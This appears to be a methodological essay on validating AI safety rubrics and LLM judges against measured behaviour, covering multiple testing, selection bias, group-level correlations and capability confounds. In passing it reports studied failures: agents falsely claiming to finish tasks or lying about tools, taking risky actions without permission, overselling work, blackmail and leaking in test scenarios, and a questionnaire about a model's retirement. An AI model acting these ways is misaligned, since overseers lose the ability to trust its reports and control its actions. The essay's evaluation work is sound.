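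In the running example, the headline result implies that the criteria overlap a lot. If the 12 criteria have equal spread, their separate correlations can combine into an overall correlation of 0.93 only if the average correlation between criteria is about 0.58. The seven significant results may therefore all reflect one finding, that the judge rated the misbehaving models lower on nearly everything.

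### Twelve criteria and six conditions

Even with a perfect judge, the team could not determine which of the 12 criteria matters. Each criterion has six condition averages, which add up to zero once their mean is subtracted, so any five determine the sixth. At most five criteria can therefore have independent patterns across the conditions, and every other criterion's pattern is an exact weighted sum of those five.

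Having only six conditions also causes problems when the team weights the criteria to predict safe behavior. With k useless criteria and six conditions, the best-fitting weights explain k/5 of the variance in the outcome on average. Three useless criteria would explain 60% of it. Five would fit the six rates perfectly, and with 12, infinitely many sets of weights would do so. Some of those sets would give admitting mistakes a large positive weight, and others would give it a negative one.

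The team's design probably supports fewer than five patterns. If the models within each of its three pairs are very similar, the data contain only two clear contrasts. More transcripts could show whether the judge scores two criteria differently within a condition, but they would not add contrasts, because each condition has only one rate of safe behavior.

To separate two criteria, the team needs conditions in which a model meets one but not the other. It could build one model that admits its mistakes but never asks before risky actions, and another that always asks but hides its mistakes. If the team added a model that does both and one that does neither, then repeated the set on several base models, it would see how much each habit contributes. This is practical for two or three criteria. Testing every combination of twelve criteria would require 4,096 versions of each base model, so the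 team should leave most of them in the overall score and make no separate claims about them.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Suppose the team drops its five weaker criteria, averages the other seven, and finds that the correlation rises from 0.93 to 0.96. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the team kept the seven that best matched these same six rates.

The psychologist Edward Cureton gave the classic demonstration in *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney* (1950). He wanted to predict the grades of 29 students. A standard vocabulary test correlated with their grades at only 0.23. He then tried a new test with 85 items, on each of which every student got a "plus" or a "minus". For each item, he compared the average grade of the students with a plus to the average of the whole class, and kept the item if the difference was more than one standard error.

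This left 24 items, of which 9 counted in a student's favor and 15 against. Scores on these items correlated with grades at 0.82, but their reliability was −0.06, which should have made such a correlation impossible.

For each student, Cureton shook 85 numbered tags, which served as the test items, in a cocktail shaker and threw them on a table. He counted every tag that landed with its number up as a plus. Cureton wrote that such correlations had one clear interpretation, "Baloney!", and rejected the advice test developers often gave at the time to interpret them "with caution".

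Small chance correlations between individual items and an outcome can produce a large correlation between the items' total and that outcome. If 24 items each correlate with the outcome at 0.28 and are otherwise unrelated, their total correlates with it at 0.82. The items share chance variation in the outcome, which adds up in the total, while their other variation mostly cancels out.

The team is more exposed to this problem than its small number of criteria might suggest, because chance correlations are more than twice as large with six conditions as with 29 students. If a researcher with six conditions took 12 useless, unrelated criteria, kept the three most strongly correlated with behavior, reversed any with negative correlations and averaged them, the average would typically correlate with behavior at about 0.85.

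### The dispute over brain imaging

The same mistake caused a public dispute in neuroscience almost sixty years later. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined studies that related brain activity to questionnaire answers. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and distress at being excluded from a game. Another reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

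Vul and colleagues thought such high correlations between personality scores and brain activity were implausible. Personality scales seldom have a reliability above 0.8, and Vul and colleagues estimated that the reliability of brain activity measurements seldom exceeds 0.7. At those reliabilities, the expected correlation would be at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if the true relation were perfect.

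A survey covered how researchers had obtained correlations between brain activity and questionnaire scores in 55 articles, and received answers about 53. A brain scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. In 28 of the 53 articles, the researchers had correlated activity in every voxel with the questionnaire scores, kept the voxels whose correlation passed a threshold, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. In a simulation with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, this procedure produced very high correlations and convincing scatterplots.

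To make the flaw obvious, they also searched 3,315 financial instruments for ones that correlated with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska over ten trading days. The ones they selected had an average correlation of −0.87.

A correction for multiple tests helps a researcher decide whether a relation exists, but it does not reduce the correlation reported for the selected results, which is too high even when the relation is real. Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected result can establish that some relation exists, though they doubted that all the studies had made the correction properly.

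Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this to a different cause, the combination of small samples and strict significance thresholds. In a small sample, a correlation must be very large to pass a strict threshold, so the correlations that pass are all very large, even when the true ones are smaller. Yarkoni suspected that the inflation was even worse than Vul and colleagues had estimated.

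Significant correlations from six conditions already tend to be too high, and, as Yarkoni points out, those that pass Bonferroni's stricter threshold tend to be even more inflated. The safety team should treat the 0.96 correlation for admitting mistakes as evidence that a relation exists in these conditions, and estimate its size from new conditions.

Barrett (2009), another commentator on the dispute, pointed out that choosing voxels is much like choosing items for a psychological test. Choosing rubric criteria is similar.

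### A coding rubric tested on real outcomes

Testing many criteria is more informative with thousands of cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a 24-feature rubric for coding agents in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. It covers agent failures (skipping tests, for example), user reactions (asking to undo a change) and technical faults. OpenAI's o3 model scored each stretch of work between a user's request and the agent's final reply. The model was not given information about whether the work succeeded, which kept the rubric scores separate from the outcome.

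For real work, success meant that the project accepted the agent's change or that at least half of its code survived into the final version. On two benchmarks, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, success meant passing automated tests. Wang and colleagues compared success rates with and without each feature and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each dataset. Their published results for some of the features show how much the two settings differ:

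| Feature | Real work | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21* | −21* |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21* | −14* |
| Misunderstood intention | −5* | −25* | −16* |
| Repeated a failed action | +6* | −20* | −19* |
| Added unrequested features | +4* | −2 | −5* |
| User asked to undo work | −13* | – | – |

The numbers are percentage-point differences in success rate, and an asterisk marks a result that remained significant after the correction. The last row has no figures for the benchmarks because users do not reply in them.

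In Wang and colleagues' full results, 8 of the 23 features passed on real work. Four of those eight were agent failures associated with more success: repeating a failed action, mismanaging files, taking risky actions without permission and adding unrequested features. Of all 13 agent failures, 8 had a positive difference, though most of the 13 differences were small. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that agent failures generally remained negatively related to success in real use.

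Longer and more ambitious tasks might explain some of the reversals, if they give an agent more chances to repeat itself and matter more to the users who accept them. Whatever the cause, correcting for multiple tests only reduces the number of false positives, so a researcher still has to check that each feature that remains significant points in the expected direction.

Wang and colleagues also combined the p-values from the different datasets into one p-value per feature. This method ignores the direction of each effect, so a feature can look consistently important even when its effects contradict each other. For example, repeating a failed action has a combined p-value below 0.001, although it was associated with more success in real work and less success on both benchmarks.

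Differences of four or five points are detectable in a large sample but not with only six conditions. However, the cases in the large sample are not fully independent, because the dataset averages about four stretches of work per conversation, and all the stretches that contributed to one proposed change share its acceptance label. The tests treat each stretch as a separate case, so some of the p-values are probably too small.

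Benchmarks resemble designed conditions because researchers control the task and can measure success cleanly. Wang and colleagues found that several features were strongly related to success in benchmarks but almost unrelated to it in real work. They also trained models to predict success from benchmark sessions alone. On real outcomes, these models had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Researchers who select criteria by how well they work under designed conditions can therefore keep the wrong ones.

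### Planning the tests

The team can avoid most of these problems by choosing one main test before collecting data. The natural choice is to test the equally weighted average of all 12 criteria against the overall rate of safe behavior. The team should record that choice and the rules for excluding transcripts in a dated plan. With a single planned test, the p-value of 0.007 for the overall score would need no correction for multiple testing. If the team tried several composites or outcomes and then called the best one the main test, it would have to correct for all of them.

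The team can test the overall score first, at the 0.05 level, and test the 12 individual criteria only if that result is significant, using Holm's method or the permutation test. This keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%. Detecting correlations for individual criteria requires more conditions, however. With Bonferroni's threshold and 80% power, the team needs about 22 conditions to detect a true correlation of 0.7 and about 49 to detect one of 0.5, compared with 14 and 29 for a single test.

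A team that wants a shorter rubric can drop criteria for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as inconsistent scoring by the judge, scores that almost never vary, or wording that repeats a prompt. Vul and colleagues recommend the same approach in brain imaging, where researchers can choose a region by its anatomy before looking at the questionnaire results.

If the team uses the outcome to choose criteria, it should test the shortened rubric on new conditions. Splitting the transcripts would not be enough. Both halves would describe the same six models, so with 50 transcripts in each half, their rubric averages would correlate at about 0.96. A criterion that happened to match the models' behavior in the first half would match it again in the second.

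If the team has too few conditions to set some aside, it can leave out one family at a time, choose the criteria using only the remaining conditions, and predict the behavior of the omitted family. It has to choose the criteria again each time, because choosing them once from all the data would let the omitted family influence the choice. With only six conditions in three families, the selected criteria will probably change from one round to the next, which is a good reason to keep all 12 criteria.

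*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) combines these practices. The study compared how six models responded to pressure on 100 prompts in each of three categories, using 330 tests of differences between models. After the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, 124 remained significant, of which about six could be expected to be false positives at a 5% false discovery rate. One comparison, on resistance to instructions that suppress a model's values, arose while Jalal-Kamali was developing the rubric, so he fixed it as a single test before collecting the main data. Because the first 20 prompts in each category had shaped the rubric, he also repeated the analysis on the other 80. This check used the same six models, so it supports claims about them but doesn't show how other models would behave.

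Finally, the team should report every test it ran. In the running example, this means all 12 correlations with their uncorrected and corrected p-values, plus any other outcomes, score cutoffs, judges and rubric versions it tried. If the team reports only the seven significant criteria, readers cannot apply a different correction or notice that the 12 criteria overlap.

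## Checking the rubric on ordinary models

All the tests so far use conditions the team built, so they can show only that the rubric tracks differences the team created. A developer choosing between release candidates needs a rubric that ranks models whose differences nobody engineered. To check this, the team has to score ordinary models, measure their behavior separately and correlate the scores with the measurements.

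### Correlations between groups and within them

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson warned about group averages in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. In the 1930 US census, states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. A reversal like this between a whole dataset and the groups inside it is called Simpson's paradox.

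To estimate the two relations separately, a researcher first correlates the group averages, which gives the between-group correlation. The researcher then subtracts each group's average from its members' scores and correlates what is left, which gives the within-group correlation. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two:

r = √(bₓbᵧ) · r_between + √((1 − bₓ)(1 − bᵧ)) · r_within

where bₓ and bᵧ are the shares of the variance in each measure that lie between groups.

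In the running example, differences between the three groups (misbehaving, ordinary and careful models) account for 97% of the variance in rubric scores and 85% of the variance in safe behavior. The between-group correlation of 0.99 therefore has a weight of 0.90 in the overall correlation, and the within-group correlation has a weight of only 0.07. Even if the within-group correlation were −1, so that the rubric ranked every pair of models within a group backward, the overall correlation would still be 0.82.

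The actual within-group correlation is 0.50, but it comes from only three pairs of models and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The team needs more ordinary models to estimate it properly.

### Failure rates in public chats and in real use

OpenAI has run a test of this kind on models it had released. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new final replies to these conversations. A judge based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, such as hate and fabricated facts. The researchers then compared each model's failure rates with its rates in real ChatGPT use, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more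 conversations per model.

Across all models and categories, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The rates span four orders of magnitude, so the correlation depends heavily on whether public chats show which failures are common and which rare, and a developer comparing two models usually knows that already.

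A pooled correlation may reveal little about a new model, as figures from Williams and colleagues show. Their forecasts, which used recent private conversations instead of WildChat, correlated with real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and model. For the 20 categories they tracked in GPT-5.4, their published rates give a correlation of 0.88. Using the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives 0.87, although those rates contain no information about GPT-5.4.

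Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate, which removes the differences between categories. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57 (permutation test, p = 0.00002). This is the more relevant figure for a safety rubric, and it is encouraging. In a related analysis, Williams and colleagues used WildChat replies to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would do better. They were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

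But the same five models appear in every category, and all come from one developer. If one model is worse in general, many categories will agree for that reason alone. The 18 categories therefore provide fewer than 18 independent cases, and the result can't show whether public chats would correctly rank models from different companies.

Sheahan and Carroll also used the same safety systems and the same grading on both sides. This makes the comparison fair, because a difference in grading can't be mistaken for a difference in behavior. But the judge may make the same errors on both sides, and a model's two ranks could then match because of those errors rather than its behavior.

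Predictions were much worse for the six categories of failure connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has few agentic conversations, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

The running example has a similar gap, because the team scores ordinary conversations but wants to predict how the model behaves with tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about described situations are unlikely to represent how an agent built on that model behaves. In one of their examples, the model reads a questionnaire in which it is explicitly stated that the company is about to retire it. A working agent would have to infer this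 from an email about a new release, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It could also do many more things than answer yes or no. They call their case preliminary and the question still open, which is a reason to measure the outcome on agents directly.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers. Each model answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was given no list of what to look for, judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. The two rankings of those eleven had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

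This is surprising because Petri uses invented, multi-turn scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Everyday replies may indicate how safely a model behaves in general, including in high-stakes situations. Or common faults such as hallucination and complying too readily may largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case both methods measure general quality. They are unsure which is right. Someone with Petri's scores for each dimension could test the second explanation by removing the dimensions that cover common faults and ranking the models again.

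Release date could also explain the agreement. Both charts plot scores against time and show similar trends, so steady improvement from one generation to the next could put the models in nearly the same order on any two reasonable measures. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would help to show whether the measures agree beyond this shared trend.

An OpenAI judge might also favor OpenAI models, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. When they switched to a judge based on o3, the ranking of the 15 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.971, with 5 of 105 pairs reversed). But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could have the same bias. They also switched judges only for this ranking, so the result doesn't show whether the judges share errors in the comparison with real use.

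### Intention questions within and between models

The distinction between groups and members matters differently when each model is a group and its runs are the members. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* asked 11 models how they intended to act in a specific task, then gave them the task. It ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the sampling settings, the system prompt and the policy that the questions described. Across three of the four tasks, stated intentions and related attitudes correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average, similar to what psychologists find in people.

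That figure describes runs of the same model. It answers whether a model acts more cautiously in runs where it states more cautious intentions. A developer choosing a model needs to know whether models that state more cautious intentions on average also act more cautiously on average. The paper's appendix estimates both relations, in standardized units and with 95% intervals:

| Task | Within a model | Between models |
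|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.54) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.43) |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 (0.09 to 0.98) | 0.16 (−0.25 to 0.57) |
| Honesty | 0.51 (0.15 to 0.87) | 0.13 (−0.35 to 0.62) |
| Implicit bias | −0.63 (−0.79 to −0.47) | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01) |

The between-model interval excludes zero only for the card game. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* nevertheless recommends using self-reports to choose between models. These estimates give that advice little support, but with 11 models they can't rule out a useful relation.

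Even the within-model correlations held only in some cases. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Pooled over the tasks, only 2 of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation. A rubric team can make the same mistake with its own data if it pools transcripts from several models. The correlation may be high because the rubric finds each model's worse conversations, even if it can't identify the worse model.

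### Checking that scores still differ

A rubric can't rank ordinary models if they all get nearly the same score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, for this problem. Four of its datasets appear to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. These three datasets may once have separated weaker models, but they now do little to distinguish the models on the leaderboard.

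Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still had enough variation to analyze. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single underlying tendency to refuse could explain 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. A statistical model with separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text made better predictions than any single scale they tried (an error of 0.258 against 0.322).

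Copyright items stood out most. Reproducing a protected text depends partly on whether the model memorized it, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. Two scales still described the results better than one after Stewart and colleagues removed those items, so two models can have the same HarmBench score and refuse quite different requests.

The single score also affected comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal score, 13 items had clearly different pass rates between the two developers. Matching the models separately on each of the three scales reduced this to one item. Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate scales may have absorbed some real differences between the developers, so the reduction doesn't prove that the 13 differences were artifacts.

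The audit compared the variance of ordinary models' scores with the variance that sampling error alone would produce. If the two are about equal, the scores give no basis for ranking the models. A team should make this comparison before testing whether the scores predict behavior. The audit did not test whether any of them do.

### Twenty ordinary models in the running example

The team now scores 20 ordinary models, using 100 conversations and 100 agentic scenarios for each. It keeps the original judge for both so that only the models change. Across the models, the standard deviation is 5 points for rubric scores and 9 percentage points for rates of safe behavior. The correlation between the two measures is 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.69 (p = 0.13).

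If scores and behavior are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 means the rubric orders about 61% of pairs correctly. The interval runs from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 74%. Given this result, the rubric is very unlikely to rank ordinary models as well as 0.93 would suggest.

The lower correlation among the 20 ordinary models does not show that the 0.93 from the six designed conditions was a mistake. The two correlations differ on a standard test (p = 0.04), but they describe different populations, and the wider spread of the designed conditions would raise their correlation even if the rubric worked equally well in both. The slopes are easier to compare. Among the 20 models, each rubric point goes with 0.63 percentage points more safe behavior, and the interval of −0.20 to 1.46 includes both the original slope of 1.02 and zero.

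Sampling error could account for the flatter slope. The average of 100 conversations has a standard error of 3 points, or a variance of 9. The 20 models' averages have a variance of 25, so only 64% of that variance reflects real differences. Noise in the scores flattens a slope in the same proportion. If the original line still held, its slope of 1.02 would appear as about 0.65, with a correlation of about 0.36, which is almost exactly the result the 20 models gave.

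A worthless rubric could have given the same result. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and shift both scores by the same amount, those errors alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36 among these models. The team can't tell from the observed correlation of 0.35 which explanation is right.

The team can choose between these explanations by having a program score the scenarios. If shared judge error produced the correlation, the correlation should fall toward zero. If the correlation holds up, the team should collect more conversations from each model, since the original line would give a correlation of about 0.44 with 900 conversations per model. The team also needs more models, about 62 for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.35.

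Correlations from a few models can mislead in either direction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared several safety tests for agents and at first found an apparent trade-off among seven models. Those better at recognizing harmless agent transcripts seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

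The team should also check whether the correlation between rubric scores and behavior holds among models from the same developer. If one company's models score high and behave well while another's score low and behave badly, the correlation could come entirely from the difference between the companies. Such a rubric might help a customer choose a supplier, but it would not help a developer compare two versions of its own model. If the team has several models from each developer, it can group them by developer and estimate the correlations within and between groups separately.

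### Predicting more than capability does

Even if the correlation of 0.35 holds up, capability might explain it. More capable models might score higher on the rubric because they write better answers, and behave more safely because they make fewer mistakes with tools. A developer could then predict safety just as well from an ordinary exam score. The rubric would lack incremental validity, meaning that it would not improve on predictions people can already make from simpler information.

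Concern about safety benchmarks grew after *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that model rankings on many of them closely followed general capability. Developers could therefore present gains in general capability as progress in safety. Later studies have had more mixed results.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. One bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, such as which of two people is strong. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. But a benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmless requests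 did not behave like a capability test.

Desai and colleagues also looked at how benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal were scored. Whether two benchmarks both used a judge model predicted the similarity of their rankings much better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. A rubric and an outcome may therefore agree only because both depend on a judge.

A partial correlation measures the relation between two variables after removing what a third one explains:

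r_partial = (rₓᵧ − rₓ꜀rᵧ꜀) / √((1 − rₓ꜀²)(1 − rᵧ꜀²))

Here x is the rubric score, y is safe behavior and c is capability. If capability correlates at 0.50 with both measures in the running example, controlling for capability lowers the correlation between them from 0.35 to (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.13. With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.55, so the team can't tell whether its rubric adds anything beyond capability.

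Wang and colleagues made this adjustment for up to 22 models, measuring capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. After the adjustment, safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this shows that scores on two similar tests correlate for reasons other than knowledge.

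Predicting a different kind of misconduct was harder. Wang and colleagues measured how often the models avoided blackmail and leaking information in fictional scenarios. After the adjustment, three agent-safety tests correlated with this outcome at 0.37, 0.28 and 0.13, and none of the correlations was significant. The researchers had only about a 35% chance of detecting the relation they were looking for, so the study leaves open whether such tests have incremental validity.

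Capability did not reliably predict safety. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 among the first 21 models, but −0.16 in a larger set of 40. The direction of the correlation also differed from one developer's models to another's. A team therefore can't reuse another study's adjustment for capability and has to measure capability in its own models. If the outcome is agentic, that measurement should include a test of tool use, because exam questions may miss the relevant skill.

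The previous model's record is another simple predictor, and it is hard to beat. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. On average the forecasts did no better (p = 0.66). They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Based on their published rates, the GPT-5.2 rates alone explain 76% of the variance in the GPT-5.4 rates on a logarithmic scale, and adding the forecasts raises this to 80%. The forecasts seem to help most when behavior changes, which is when a developer most needs them.

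The team can test response length and release date with the same formula. Adjusting for length requires some judgment, because if careful models write more to explain risks, the adjustment also removes part of what the rubric should detect. Release date is simpler, since a rubric that only identifies newer models provides no information beyond the date itself. With 20 models, the team should choose one or two such variables in advance, because each additional adjustment widens the interval.

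Fitz and colleagues suggest designing conditions that change a trait but not capability. These conditions can show that a safety score reflects more than capability, but not how much of the difference between ordinary models comes from that trait, so the team still needs the adjusted correlation.

### When ordinary models rarely misbehave

In everyday use, ordinary models commit the most serious failures too rarely to compare, which is the main objection to testing them. They misbehave more often in agentic test scenarios, which researchers write to tempt a model. In the running example, the two original ordinary models acted unsafely in 19% and 32% of these scenarios. Some other failures are frequent enough to compare even in everyday use. Four of the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, including fabricated facts and lying about tools, occurred more than 200 times per 100,000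 GPT-5.4 replies.

A larger sample may be enough to catch rarer failures. With 100,000 replies, Sheahan and Carroll had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs about 3 times per 100,000. Comparing how often two models produce such rare failures takes far more replies. If one model fails 10 times per 100,000 replies and another 15 times, a study needs about 784,000 replies from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 250 and 375 per 100,000, about 31,000 replies from each are enough.

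No realistic sample will cover the rarest disasters. As Williams and colleagues note, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. They propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this when estimating the overall rate. That works only if researchers can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

The team can also grade outcomes by severity instead of recording only whether a disaster happened. For example, copying a private file to the wrong folder is worse than opening it, but less bad than emailing it to a stranger. Suppose severity is normally distributed and the team records only whether it passes a threshold that 1% of scenarios reach. The yes-or-no record then has a correlation of only 0.27 with severity, and the team would need about 14 times as many scenarios to estimate a weak relation as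 precisely as it could with the full grades.

However, grades can still reflect capability as well as safety. AgentHarm scores agents on how much of a harmful task they complete, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that tries and fails therefore counts as safe. A team should grade what the agent attempted separately from what it achieved.

Mild failures can stand in for serious ones. Transluce found mild overselling in about a third of public coding sessions, so a few hundred sessions per model would give a useful comparison. Where both mild and severe failures occur, the team can test whether models that exaggerate small things also hide dangerous ones by checking whether the rate of mild failures predicts the rate of severe ones across models. Until it has that evidence, it should limit its claim to mild failures.

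Developers can also get ordinary variation from checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during training. Early checkpoints often behave worse than the finished model without being prompted to. A developer can score dozens of them without building anything new.

Checkpoints from one training run share an origin, so 30 of them are far from equivalent to 30 independent models. Almost everything about them also changes in the same direction as training continues. If rubric scores, safe behavior, capability and response length all rise together, any two of them will correlate highly. The team should therefore correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next, or compare checkpoints from different runs at the same stage of training. If safe behavior usually drops between the same checkpoints as the rubric score, steady improvement can't explain the correlation.
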